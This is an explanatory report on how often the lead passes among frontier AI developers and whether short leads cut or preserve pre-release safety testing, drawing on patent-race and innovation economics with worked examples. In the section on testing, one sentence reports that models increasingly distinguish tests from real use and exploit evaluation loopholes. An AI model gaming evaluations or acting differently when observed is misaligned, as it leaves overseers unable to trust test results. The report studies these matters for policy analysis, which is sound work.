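# Frequent Lead Changes Among Frontier AI Developers and Their Effect on Safety Investment

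## What lead changes are and how they could affect safety

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led publicly available AI models for about a year, and no model has led for a similar period since. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the models that led between GPT-4 and June 2026 typically stayed in front for about seven weeks. Epoch ranks models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model. The difference is partly because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out. But as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out, new leaders also now arrive sooner and improve on the previous leader by less.

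The companies that overtake one another also decide how long to test a model before releasing it to the public. Frequent lead changes might make them test less, because a company that expects a rival to launch next week has a reason to launch this week. But frequent changes might also have the opposite effect, because a lead that lasts two months is worth less than one that lasts a year, so a company should be willing to risk less to gain it.

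A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability yet released. In late 2026 the clear cases are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 level at 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October, with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, put two newer models at the top, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are further behind. Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China found that every model that had led the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average.

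### From training to release

Training a frontier model is slow, and a developer has usually done most of it by the time a rival's launch looks close. At that point, the developer can save time mostly in the steps after training.

Evaluation often starts during training. Staff measure what the model can do, including whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Many developers have published safety policies that say how they will respond to the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protections, and nine cover when or how often the company will run evaluations. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat needs safeguards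 before release. Good evaluation takes effort because testers have to draw out everything the model can do, and a low score may only mean that they prompted it poorly. A developer could easily save a few days by testing less thoroughly, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

Red teams also attack the model to find failures, including ways past its restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that finding none does not mean the risk is low, since red teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs.

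If the tests turn up a problem, the developer adds safeguards. It can train the model further, install filters that block dangerous requests, or limit who gets access. Then it ought to test again, since a fix can fail or break something else. A fixed launch date probably does the most harm at this stage, because the schedule leaves time for only the first round of tests.

Some developers also let outside evaluators, such as specialist organisations or government institutes, examine the model before release. The testing window is the time that internal and outside evaluators have with a model before its release. Outside evaluators depend on the company for access, so if the model is late and the launch date doesn't change, their part of the window gets shorter.

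The company makes the final decision to release a model. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can also release a model in stages. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public on October 13. A limited release can expose problems that the tests missed, but a company under pressure can shorten or skip it.

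A week of testing may also provide less assurance than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests apart from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

### What counts as a lead change

A lead change happens when a new model takes first place on a stated measure of capability, whichever company made it. Which model leads can depend on the measure. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranked GPT-6 Astra first on the overall ECI but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis's separate index (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, while Epoch placed it at the top alongside Claude Fable 5.2. Later scores can also reverse a narrow lead. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro on the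 ECI by one point, but Epoch's later table puts GPT-5.5 Pro back in front by 0.3 points.

Leapfrogging happens when a company that was behind overtakes the leader, and self-replacement happens when the leader's new model displaces its old one. OpenAI went through both in the autumn of 2025, when its GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5 in October and Google's Gemini 3 Pro displaced GPT-5 Pro in November.

A lead spell is the time between taking first place and losing it, and its length depends on whether one counts models or companies. GPT-5 led for 61 days, but OpenAI led for at least 103 days with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro together. Competitive pressure comes from rival companies, so the company's spell is usually more relevant. The seven-week figure for models makes developers look easier to overtake than they are.

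The prize is how much more a company gains by leading than by not leading. It can include sales, publicity, investment and recruits. Some of this may last only as long as the lead. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reports that IT teams at several large businesses avoid long-term commitments to one model so that they can switch providers. If most customers did this, a developer would earn its prize only until a better model arrived. If customers tend to stay with their provider, a few weeks in the lead could bring in sales for years.

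### What safety investment consists of

Safety investment is the time, staff and computing power that a developer uses to find and reduce its models' risks, plus the revenue it gives up to do so. Some of these can rise while others fall, which makes it hard to tell whether companies are investing less in safety.

The testing window is the easiest to count, but its length in days is only a rough measure of how thorough the testing is. A developer that doubles its safety staff and automates half of its tests could shorten the window and still learn more about the model. Another could keep a long window and do very little testing during it.

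Safeguards can even help a company sell sooner. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A developer in a hurry might well spend more on such safeguards, because they allow it to sell to the general public.

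Developers may also be willing to delay, either by holding back a finished model or by pacing, which means deliberately advancing capability more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Supporting a slowdown that everyone joins is much easier than slowing down alone, so these statements are weak evidence of what any one company would give up by itself.

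### Two hypotheses

The compression hypothesis is the more familiar one. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it, developers feel pressure to answer a competitor's breakthrough with their own releases, and often cut planned safety evaluations short. When no rival is close, an extra week of testing delays a developer's revenue by a week, but when a rival is about to release a better model, that week could lose the developer first place. If the lead changes often, some rival is nearly always about to launch.

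The smaller-prize hypothesis is that frequent lead changes make first place less valuable. A company that expects to lose the lead within weeks, whatever it does, has less reason to spend heavily on gaining it or to risk a public failure in the process. It will also get another chance to take the lead with its next model.

The compression hypothesis would gain support if the same developer tested for less time when a rival's launch was near than when it wasn't, especially if it cut short the testing it had planned. The smaller-prize hypothesis predicts that developers would keep to their planned dates when a rival launches, accept second place for a while, and spend less on getting ahead as leads get shorter. A general fall in testing time wouldn't show which hypothesis is right, since better tools or competition unrelated to lead changes could cause it. Both hypotheses could also be right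 about different decisions. The size of the prize probably matters most when a company sets next year's budget, and the nearness of a rival probably matters most when the company has a finished model and a launch date.

### Hazard rates and equilibria

Many of the models that bear on this question rely on two concepts. The first is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a leading model faces a 10% chance each week of losing first place. If it keeps the lead for three weeks, its chance of losing it in the fourth is still 10%, even though its chance at the start of lasting all four weeks was about 66%. A constant hazard rate of a little over 9% a week would produce a median lead of seven weeks. Researchers also use hazard rates for disasters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard rate of a disaster that ends both firms'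 profits depends on how far capability is ahead of safety.

Hazard rates also show how closely the two hypotheses can balance. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a finished model that would lead on release, and that leading is worth $10 million a week. In a slow market, where the leader has a 2% chance of losing its place each week, a lead lasts 50 weeks on average and is worth $500 million. In a fast market, where the chance is 10%, a lead lasts ten weeks on average and is worth $100 million. If the developer tests for one more week, assume that a rival has the same weekly chance of launching first, and that the developer then misses its turn in the lead. The extra week therefore carries a 2% risk of losing $500 million in the slow market and a 10% risk of losing $100 million in the fast one. The expected loss is $10 million in both, because the rival in the fast market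 is five times as likely to launch first but the lead is worth a fifth as much.

The two effects stop cancelling if part of the prize outlasts the lead. If reaching first place also brings in customers worth $100 million who stay after the next lead change, the extra week of testing costs $12 million in the slow market and $20 million in the fast one, which is the compression effect. Without those customers, the smaller prize can matter more. If a developer can reach first place only by skipping a whole stage of testing, at an expected cost to itself of $200 million in lawsuits and lost trust, skipping it is worthwhile for a $500 million lead but not for a $100 million one. The effect of frequent lead changes on safety therefore depends a good deal on whether customers stay.

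The other concept is equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose two developers have equally good models and can each test for four weeks or eight. If both test for eight weeks, each earns $50 million. If both test for four, each earns $40 million, because the less-tested models cause more trouble. If only one tests for four, it launches first and earns $70 million, while the other earns $20 million. Each developer does better with four weeks whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to test for four weeks, although both would prefer that they each test for eight.

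If the prize is smaller, so that the early launcher earns $45 million and the later one $35 million, testing for eight weeks each also becomes an equilibrium, because neither developer gains by launching early on its own. Testing for four weeks each is still an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to rush earns $40 million by rushing too and $35 million by waiting. The smaller prize makes longer testing possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

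### What each kind of evidence can show

Invented numbers can show what would follow from a set of assumptions, but not whether the assumptions fit real companies. Formal economic models share this weakness to some degree. Their results can also look contradictory when they are about different things. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry into more pieces shifts its resources toward speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition generally leads to higher safety investment, but the competitors in the second paper are firms that buy access to an AI model and build products on it. Safety failures cost these firms money, so the provider can charge them more for a safer model. Neither result is about lead changes, since an industry could have several close rivals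 and still keep the same leader for years.

Laboratory experiments put real people in a simulated race where researchers set the payoffs and see every choice, which nobody can do with a company. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more likely to choose the option labelled Unsafe. However, participants don't have boards, regulators or customers. The finding is also about being behind, rather than about how often the lead changes. Frequent lead changes put each company behind more often but also make it easier to catch up, and the combined effect isn't obvious.

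Studies of other industries can draw on long records of how firms behaved with real money at stake. Sometimes they can also use a change in competition that came from outside, such as a new law, which helps separate cause from coincidence. But AI developers may not respond in the same way.

The record of AI releases shows how often the lead changes, but not what happened inside a company before each launch. Data on testing time are the closest evidence of how lead changes affect safety investment. Some companies have reportedly shortened testing, but companies choose much of what they disclose, and the number of days spent testing doesn't show how many people were involved or how thorough they were. How companies behave is the most direct evidence of their willingness to delay, but also the hardest to interpret. A developer that postpones a launch may be fixing a safety problem or may be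 short of computing power, and in both cases it has good reason to describe the delay as caution.

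## Patent-race models: when a company that is behind keeps racing

A rival that falls behind puts pressure on the leader only if it keeps racing. Economists have studied whether it will keep racing using models of patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery takes most or all of the reward. Around 1980, they had two kinds of model, which led to opposite conclusions. In one, past research had no effect on a firm's chance of making the discovery today, so nobody could be ahead and everyone kept spending until someone won. In the other, research involved no luck, and a firm that was even slightly behind gave up, so the leader could carry on as though it had no rivals.

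Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) concluded in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a follower with a good chance of winning keeps racing only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite.

### Why a tiny head start can end the race

Their first model has two firms and one patent worth V. Research costs c per unit of time, and firms can do it at only one speed. A firm's experience is the time it has spent on research, and its hazard rate of discovery, μ, rises with experience. Until someone makes the discovery, a firm's expected profit per unit of time is μV − c, which is negative while the firm is inexperienced and positive later. Adding up these amounts gives the value of the race to the firm:

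Π = ∫ e^(−rt) S(t) [μ(t)V − c] dt

Here r is the discount rate, which makes later money worth less, and S(t) is the probability that neither firm has made the discovery by time t. S(t) falls faster when both firms do research, so a rival hurts a firm by making the race more likely to end before the firm's early spending pays off.

The result holds only if a firm racing alone expects a profit and two firms that both race until the discovery expect a loss. Without the second condition, each firm would keep racing regardless of what the other did, and no head start could drive either one out.

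Suppose, using invented figures, that the patent is worth $150 million, research costs each firm $100 million a year, and a firm with t years of experience has a hazard rate of discovery of t per year. Ignoring discounting, a lone firm takes 1.25 years on average and expects a profit of about $25 million. If two firms start together, the race lasts 0.89 years on average, so each spends about $89 million for an even chance at $150 million and expects to lose about $14 million.

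If one firm starts a day early and both race to the end, the follower wins almost half the time. But in equilibrium the follower never starts. Backward induction, which means working out the last decisions first, shows why. After about eight weeks, the leader has enough experience to break even from then on, even if its rival never leaves, so it will certainly stay. The follower reaches its own break-even point slightly later, so when the leader becomes certain to stay, the follower still expects a loss and quits.

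Both firms can foresee this in week seven. The leader stays because it has to last only one more week to have the race to itself, and the follower leaves because it has nothing to gain by waiting. The same argument then applies to week six and every earlier week.

Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption. Mathematicians use ε for a very small quantity, and preemption means securing a position early enough that rivals give up or never enter. The argument assumes that firms can't commit to future research. A follower that could commit to doing research no matter what might make the leader give up instead. AI developers that sign long contracts for computing power may have partly made this commitment, which would make them harder to drive out than the firms in the model.

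The paper also distinguishes overtaking a rival from getting lucky. In this first model, a follower that stayed in the race could make the discovery first only by luck, since it could never catch up in experience while the leader kept working. Fudenberg and colleagues use "leapfrogging" only for overtaking in knowledge, and they find that this possibility keeps a follower in the race.

### Two ways to overtake

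Splitting the research into stages makes overtaking possible. In the paper's second model, a firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can start on the patentable one, and everyone learns immediately when a firm has made it. A firm with less experience may make the preliminary discovery first. It then has better prospects than its rival, which may quit.

Suppose that firms in the second stage succeed at a constant rate θ and pay c₂ per year. A firm that is alone in that stage expects a profit of M, and each of two firms expects W:

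M = (θV − c₂) / (r + θ)

W = (θV − c₂) / (r + 2θ)

The second θ appears because the rival can also end the race. For illustration, suppose the patent is worth $1 billion, the discount rate is 10% a year, the second-stage success rate is 0.45 a year and the second stage costs $120 million a year. Then M is 330/0.55, or $600 million, and W is 330/1.00, or $330 million.

Suppose the first stage has a constant success rate of 0.5 a year and one firm has just completed it. If the laggard succeeds too, it only draws level, which is worth $330 million. Its expected gain from staying is 0.5 × $330 million, or $165 million a year, so it keeps racing if first-stage research costs less than that and drops out if it costs more.

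At a cost of $250 million, then, the laggard would quit. If both firms raced to the end regardless, each would expect to lose about $50 million, so in the first model a small head start would settle the race. Here, both firms enter because each has a 0.5 chance per year of reaching a position worth $600 million and can stop spending if it falls behind. Each expects to make about $45 million. They compete until the first breakthrough, after which only the winner continues.

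If the first-stage success rate rises with experience, the follower may quit at the start, race until a certain date, or keep racing as long as the leader hasn't had an early breakthrough. An early breakthrough by the follower can drive the leader out, but a later one may leave the follower sharing the second stage with a rival that has become too experienced to quit.

The laggard's limit also depends on the size of the prize. If the patent is worth $900 million instead of $1 billion, W falls to $285 million and the limit falls to about $143 million a year. A laggard that pays $150 million a year would therefore stay in the race for the $1 billion patent but leave the race for the $900 million one. This agrees with the part of the smaller-prize hypothesis that concerns spending to get ahead.

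Followers can also overtake if their rivals are slow to notice what they're doing. In the paper's third model, research involves no luck. Each firm needs a fixed number of steps to finish, and in each period it can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It finds out what its rival did only after the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the patent goes to the firm that has gone further, with ties broken at random.

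A leader that is one step ahead would prefer the cheaper pace, but a follower could then take two steps and catch up before the leader noticed. If the leader always took two steps, the follower would give up, and the leader's extra spending would be unnecessary. Each firm must therefore be unpredictable in equilibrium.

For example, suppose the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the patent is worth $100 million, one step costs $10 million, and two cost $25 million. The leader takes two steps half the time. The follower gives up 70% of the time and takes two steps otherwise. It catches up in 15% of cases and wins half of those. On average it breaks even, because taking two steps costs $25 million and gives it a 50% chance of tying for the patent.

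A follower that is two or more steps behind quits immediately, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace. Halving the delay halves the largest gap at which a follower still competes, and as the delay approaches zero, even the smallest lead is again enough to make the follower quit. A larger prize makes both firms work harder and makes leapfrogging more likely.

### Whether effort peaks when rivals are level

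A firm that stays in the race can also change how hard it works. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players who take turns choosing how far to advance, with no luck involved. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and when competition does affect its behavior, it does so only at the beginning. *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers's doctoral thesis (1985), shows that in this model a player who values the prize more or is more patient can make its rival give up even when the rival is closer to the finish.

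When research involves luck, the follower usually keeps trying. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Vickers had already calculated an example with three stages, in which a firm's chance of completing a stage depends on its current effort. The table shows each firm's effort for a prize worth 1, measured as its hazard rate of completing the current stage.

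| Stages left: leader, follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Combined effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3, 3 (level) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

A leader with one stage left wins about 80% of the time against a rival with two. If the follower catches up, both firms raise their effort to 0.67, which more than doubles the combined total. A leader two stages ahead exerts less than half the effort of a leader one stage ahead, even though both have one stage left.

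Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached similar conclusions with a two-stage race. They proved that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder if the follower catches up. When the firms are level, the former leader has more to lose, the former follower has more to gain, and each responds to the other's extra effort.

The effect of one firm first pulling ahead is harder to predict. The new leader is closer to the prize, which encourages it to speed up, but it can also relax if its rival slows down. When Grossman and Shapiro simulated the race with many different costs, prizes and discount rates, the leader usually sped up and the follower slowed down or quit. The follower was most likely to quit when fixed costs were high or the prize was small. No firm in the simulations worked harder after falling behind, though Grossman and Shapiro also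 constructed a special case in which one would.

Real firms sometimes respond to falling behind by working harder. When the chip company Transmeta unveiled a low-power processor in 2000, Intel promised to match its power consumption in the first half of 2001. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, uses this example to argue that the earlier models are incomplete. In most of them, a firm's past work within its current stage has no effect on its chance of finishing that stage. He lets each firm's hazard rate depend on its current effort and its accumulated knowledge. A firm that already knows a lot has a good chance of success, so it can cut back, while a firm that knows less has to keep spending.

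In most versions Doraszelski solved, the follower spends more than the leader, and combined spending is highest when the firms are unequal. The exception is the version with increasing returns to knowledge, where each addition raises the chance of success by more than the last. There, the follower spends less at first and more later, and competition is fiercest when the firms are equal.

So effort need not peak when rivals are level, although most of these models predict that it will. In one laboratory test, reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players did invest most when tied and least when behind. Which prediction applies to AI depends largely on whether knowledge has increasing returns. Returns may well be increasing if better models help companies do the research for the next ones, and in that case Doraszelski's model also predicts that effort peaks in close races.

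### How well the models fit AI

Developing a frontier model involves several stages, and a company that is behind overall can still have the next important idea. In this respect, the two-stage race describes AI better than the first model does. But it assumes that everyone learns of a breakthrough immediately, and AI companies can keep theirs secret for months.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, describes how such information gets out. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, so rivals also learned how capable the model was. In another case, OpenAI reported that it had started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The second case fits the observation-delay model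 fairly well, because OpenAI reacted quickly once it heard the rumours. In Ding's own model, news of progress makes a rival speed up if it can still catch up, but would discourage it if the lead were out of reach.

Secrecy may also affect when companies release their models. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models firms that keep improving an innovation and must decide when to patent it, where the first to file gains an advantage. If firms can see each other's progress, each files early for fear of being beaten, which makes the other file earlier still. When progress is private, this fear is weaker, though it grows over time, and firms wait longer on average.

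A developer with an unreleased model faces a similar decision. If the comparison holds, leaks about a rival's progress would lead developers to launch sooner. Secrecy would help followers overtake, as in the observation-delay model, but it would also reduce the hurry before each launch. Lead changes could then be frequent without every release being rushed. However, the firms in this model use the extra time to improve their product, and the model does not include testing.

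Another difference is that the follower in most patent-race models has to do all its own research, while AI companies can learn from a rival's published work and products. *Agreements Have a Clock (2026)* models the lead as a gap that grows with the leader's progress and shrinks with the follower's own research and copying. Copying shrinks the gap in proportion to its size. If the leader gains 10 points a year, the follower's own research adds 8, and copying closes the gap at a rate of 50% a year, a gap of 10 points shrinks towards 4 but never closes. The follower can overtake only if its own research is faster than the leader's progress, so imitation can explain why rivals stay close but can't explain leapfrogging by itself.

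How hard firms race also depends on what the follower can copy. Copying the leader's partial results brings the follower level, and in Grossman and Shapiro's model both firms work hardest when they are level. Being able to copy the finished discovery weakens the incentive to come first. Doraszelski found that spending falls as the loser's share of the reward rises, and that when imitation is free and immediate, both firms invest too little because each would benefit from the other's discovery.

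The biggest difference between a patent race and competition in AI is that AI has no single finish line. A patent ends the race, but the company with the best AI model can lose first place a few weeks later. Vickers also solved a tug-of-war model, in which the winner is the first to get a set number of stages ahead. This may be closer to how AI companies compete, although he thought that few real competitions worked this way. When the leader is one stage ahead, it works as hard as it did when the two were tied, and its rival works half as hard. When it is two stages ahead, its effort is half of what it was when tied, and the rival's is an eighth. The leader then has an 80% chance of completing the next stage first, so a lead tends to grow. Frequent lead changes among AI companies suggest that something counteracts this tendency, and imitation and hidden progress are both plausible causes.

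A simpler possible explanation is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each expect to profit even if the others stay in the market. A head start can drive out a rival only if the market is too small for everyone to make money, so a company that expects to profit while behind can keep racing without any hope of overtaking. The fact that all three are still racing doesn't show which explanation is right.

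In the models of Vickers, Grossman and Shapiro, and Doraszelski, effort depends on the companies' current positions, not on how often they have swapped places, so the models don't show that lead changes themselves raise effort. Two companies that are level after five lead changes would work exactly as hard as two that have been level all along. The findings are about close competition, and they apply to lead changes only because companies that keep overtaking each other are usually close.

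None of these patent-race models includes a safety choice. Firms decide whether to race, how hard to work and, in some models, when to reveal what they have, but they can't test a product before releasing it, and a bad product can't harm them or anyone else. The models therefore predict how hard firms work but not how much they test. A company that works harder because a rival has caught up might move staff and computing power from testing to research, or it might raise more money and expand both. To predict which, a model must include some harm from releasing an unsafe product. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* builds on the work of Fudenberg, Harris, Vickers and their co-authors by adding a risk of disaster that all the racing companies share.

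## How much a short-lived lead is worth

Economists have also studied races with no final winner, in which each leader earns extra profit only until a rival overtakes it. *Innovation and Industry Evolution* (Reinganum, 1985) models such a race as a sequence of innovations. One firm holds a temporary monopoly while challengers work on the next product, and one of them soon displaces that firm.

Economists call this creative destruction, after Joseph Schumpeter. In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a theory of economic growth on it. In their model, outsiders do the research, the winner takes the whole market, and its profits stop when the next innovation arrives. If the leading product earns π a year, r is the discount rate and h is the hazard rate of replacement, an innovation is worth:

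V = π / (r + h)

At a discount rate of 10%, a product that earns $100 million a year is worth $286 million if a replacement arrives every four years on average, and $91 million if one arrives every year. More research in the next round would bring the replacement sooner, so firms that expect a lot of it do less research now.

In his thesis, Vickers solved a version of Reinganum's model in which the innovations never end. The incumbent does no research, because a new product would only replace the monopoly it already has. Each challenger's effort x, measured as its hazard rate of success, satisfies:

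(n − ½)x² + rx = π

Here n is the number of firms, including the incumbent, and x also equals the prize. If π is 1 and r is close to zero, the prize is 0.82 with two firms and 0.47 with five. Each challenger therefore puts in 42% less effort with five firms, but the lead changes 2.3 times as often because four firms are chasing it instead of one.

### Whether leaders pull away or take turns

AI companies keep selling their models after being overtaken, so they lose less by falling from first place than the firms in these economic models do. Vickers examined how much this matters in *The Evolution of Market Structure When There Is a Sequence of Innovations* (1986). In his model, two firms bid for a series of patents, and each patent gives the winner the lowest production costs until the next patent is awarded.

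Suppose a leader and a laggard are bidding for the last patent. If the leader wins, it earns $10 million and the laggard earns nothing. If the laggard wins, it earns $7 million and the old leader earns $2 million. The leader will bid up to $8 million and the laggard up to $7 million, so the leader pulls further ahead. Now suppose second place earns more. If the leader wins, it earns $8 million and the laggard earns $3 million. If the laggard wins, it earns $7 million and the old leader earns $5 million. The leader will then bid only up to $3 million and the laggard up to $4 million, so the laggard takes the lead.

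In both cases, the winner is the firm whose victory gives the two firms the higher combined profit. Vickers proved that the firms alternate throughout the sequence if their combined profits are always higher when their costs are closer. If the higher-cost firm always earns nothing, the leader wins every time. *Market Leadership with a Sequence of History Dependent Patent Races* (Delbono, 1989) extended the analysis to innovations too small to carry the laggard past its rival, and again found that either pattern could occur.

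For AI, this suggests that a small prize for leading may cause frequent lead changes as well as result from them, since the leader would fight harder to stay first if second place were ruinous.

*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) added luck and let both firms adjust their effort continuously. The gap between the firms still tends to move in the direction that raises their combined payoff. But because that payoff now includes the cost of their research, the laggard works harder than the leader in some simulations, even though every other influence favours the leader.

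A leader may also keep investing because somebody else will innovate if it doesn't. *Innovation by Leaders* (Etro, 2004) assumes that the leader commits to a research budget first and that outsiders then enter as long as they expect a profit. If the leader does less research, new entrants make up the difference, so the next product arrives just as soon. The leader therefore can't protect its current profits by holding back, and it invests more than any entrant. For example, if a firm's success rate rises with the square root of its spending and entry costs a fifth of what the innovation is worth, the leader spends 56% more than each entrant.

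With a fixed number of firms, the result reverses, and the leader invests less than each of its rivals. Etro concludes that a market with constant leapfrogging must have barriers to entry. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, since training is expensive and only a few companies take turns in first place. But the leaders also replace their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 Pro, so they are not as passive as the incumbents in models that follow Reinganum.

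### Why level rivals may work hardest

Short leads also leave companies closer together, which can make them work harder. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) argues that a firm cares about the difference between its profits before and after an innovation. Two level firms that compete fiercely earn little, so each gains a lot by pulling ahead. In this model, the laggard must catch up before it can take the lead, although according to the paper, allowing small leapfrogs would barely change the results.

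In the version with very large innovations, the leader rests and two level firms each choose an effort x that satisfies:

x²/2 + (r + h)x = Γ/β

Γ is the extra profit from pulling ahead, β sets the cost of research, and h is now the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying alone. Easier copying has the same effect on effort as a higher discount rate, because it shortens the lead a firm is working for. But it also makes the firms level more often, which is when they try hardest.

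The table shows how the two effects combine for one set of invented values: a 5% discount rate, a gain of 0.5 from pulling ahead, a gain of 0.3 from catching up, and a β of 1.

| Rate of catching up by copying, per year | Effort of each level firm | Share of time level | Advances in the best technology, per year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.95 | 23% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 42% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 96% | 0.19 |

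Moderate copying cuts the effort of firms that are level with their rivals by more than a third, yet the technology advances slightly faster. With very easy copying, a lead is worth so little that progress slows sharply. So shortening leads can speed up an industry's progress up to a point and slow it beyond that, and we can't tell from the theory which side of that point AI is on.

British industry shows a similar curve. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) compared patents with profit margins at 311 firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition, and at every level it was higher in industries whose firms were technologically close. The study supports the claim about close rivals, but it measured competition by profit margins, so it doesn't test the effect of lead changes.

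### The prize when two companies keep swapping places

A simple calculation shows how the prize depends on turnover alone. Two companies swap places at a constant hazard rate L. The leader earns a per week and the follower earns b. If V₁ is the value of leading and V₂ the value of following, then:

rV₁ = a − L(V₁ − V₂)

rV₂ = b + L(V₁ − V₂)

Each equation sets the return on a position equal to its current profit plus the expected gain or loss from a swap. Subtracting the second from the first gives the prize:

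V₁ − V₂ = (a − b) / (r + 2L)

L counts twice because a swap takes the lead from one company and gives it to the other. The leader stays ahead for 1/L weeks on average, and then its rival has the same advantage over it. If we ignore discounting, the prize is therefore only half of 1/L weeks of the extra profit, a − b.

Epoch AI puts the median lead for models since GPT-4 at seven weeks, which implies that L is about 0.099 per week. The average lead is then ten weeks, and the prize is about five weeks of extra profit. With a median lead of 52 weeks, the prize would be about 37.5 weeks of extra profit. The true prize for AI companies is probably more than five weeks, since a company's lead can outlast a single model's.

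*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a related argument about countries. It criticises the assumption that a country can win a durable lead by loosening its rules, and points out that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. In the formula, a narrowing gap would reduce the prize by lowering a − b, but L could stay at zero because the gap can narrow without the lead changing hands.

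### Four weeks of testing

The prize also determines how much a company risks by waiting. Suppose a follower has a finished model that would take first place today, but holds it back for four weeks of testing. If a rival launches something better during that time, the follower misses its turn in first place.

| | Median lead of 7 weeks | Median lead of 52 weeks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prize, in weeks of extra profit | 5.0 | 37.5 |
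| Chance that a rival launches first | 33% | 5% |
| Expected loss from being overtaken, in weeks of extra profit | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The rival is about six times as likely to launch first in the fast market, but the prize is less than a seventh as large, so the expected loss from being overtaken is slightly smaller. Waiting also costs the company the profits it could have earned during those four weeks. With those profits included, the total cost of waiting is still slightly lower in the fast market, at about 3.7 weeks of extra profit compared with 3.9 in the slow one.

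This illustration rests on several assumptions. The two companies are equally strong, and the chance of a lead change is the same every week. A week in the lead brings the same extra profit in both markets. The company has no other model to launch during the four weeks, its rival doesn't speed up on learning of the delay, and testing brings no commercial benefit. Most importantly, a lead brings no further benefit once it ends.

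The calculation also treats the rate of turnover as fixed, although the companies' haste is part of what causes it. If both companies slowed down enough to double the length of each lead, the value of a lead would double too, and each would have more to gain by speeding up again. The low value of a short lead may therefore moderate the race, but it's unlikely to end it.

### What would make a short lead worth rushing for

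Customers who stay would reverse this result, as in the earlier example of an extra week of testing. A one-off gain worth 1.1 weeks of extra profit is enough to make waiting costlier where the lead changes often. If the company could win a similar group of customers each time it regained the lead, the threshold would be about 2.2 weeks.

Customers of AI companies switch products, but not immediately. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) measured how quickly individual model versions lose their share of paid use. In its first year, a frontier version lost 2.56 log points to other products, four fifths of them to newer rivals. At a steady rate, this would halve its share about every 14 weeks, which is twice the median time a model stays in first place. Some of those customers moved to the same company's next model, so companies probably keep customers for longer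 than individual versions do. A lasting gain worth a week or two of extra profit seems quite plausible, so the calculation only weakly supports the smaller-prize hypothesis.

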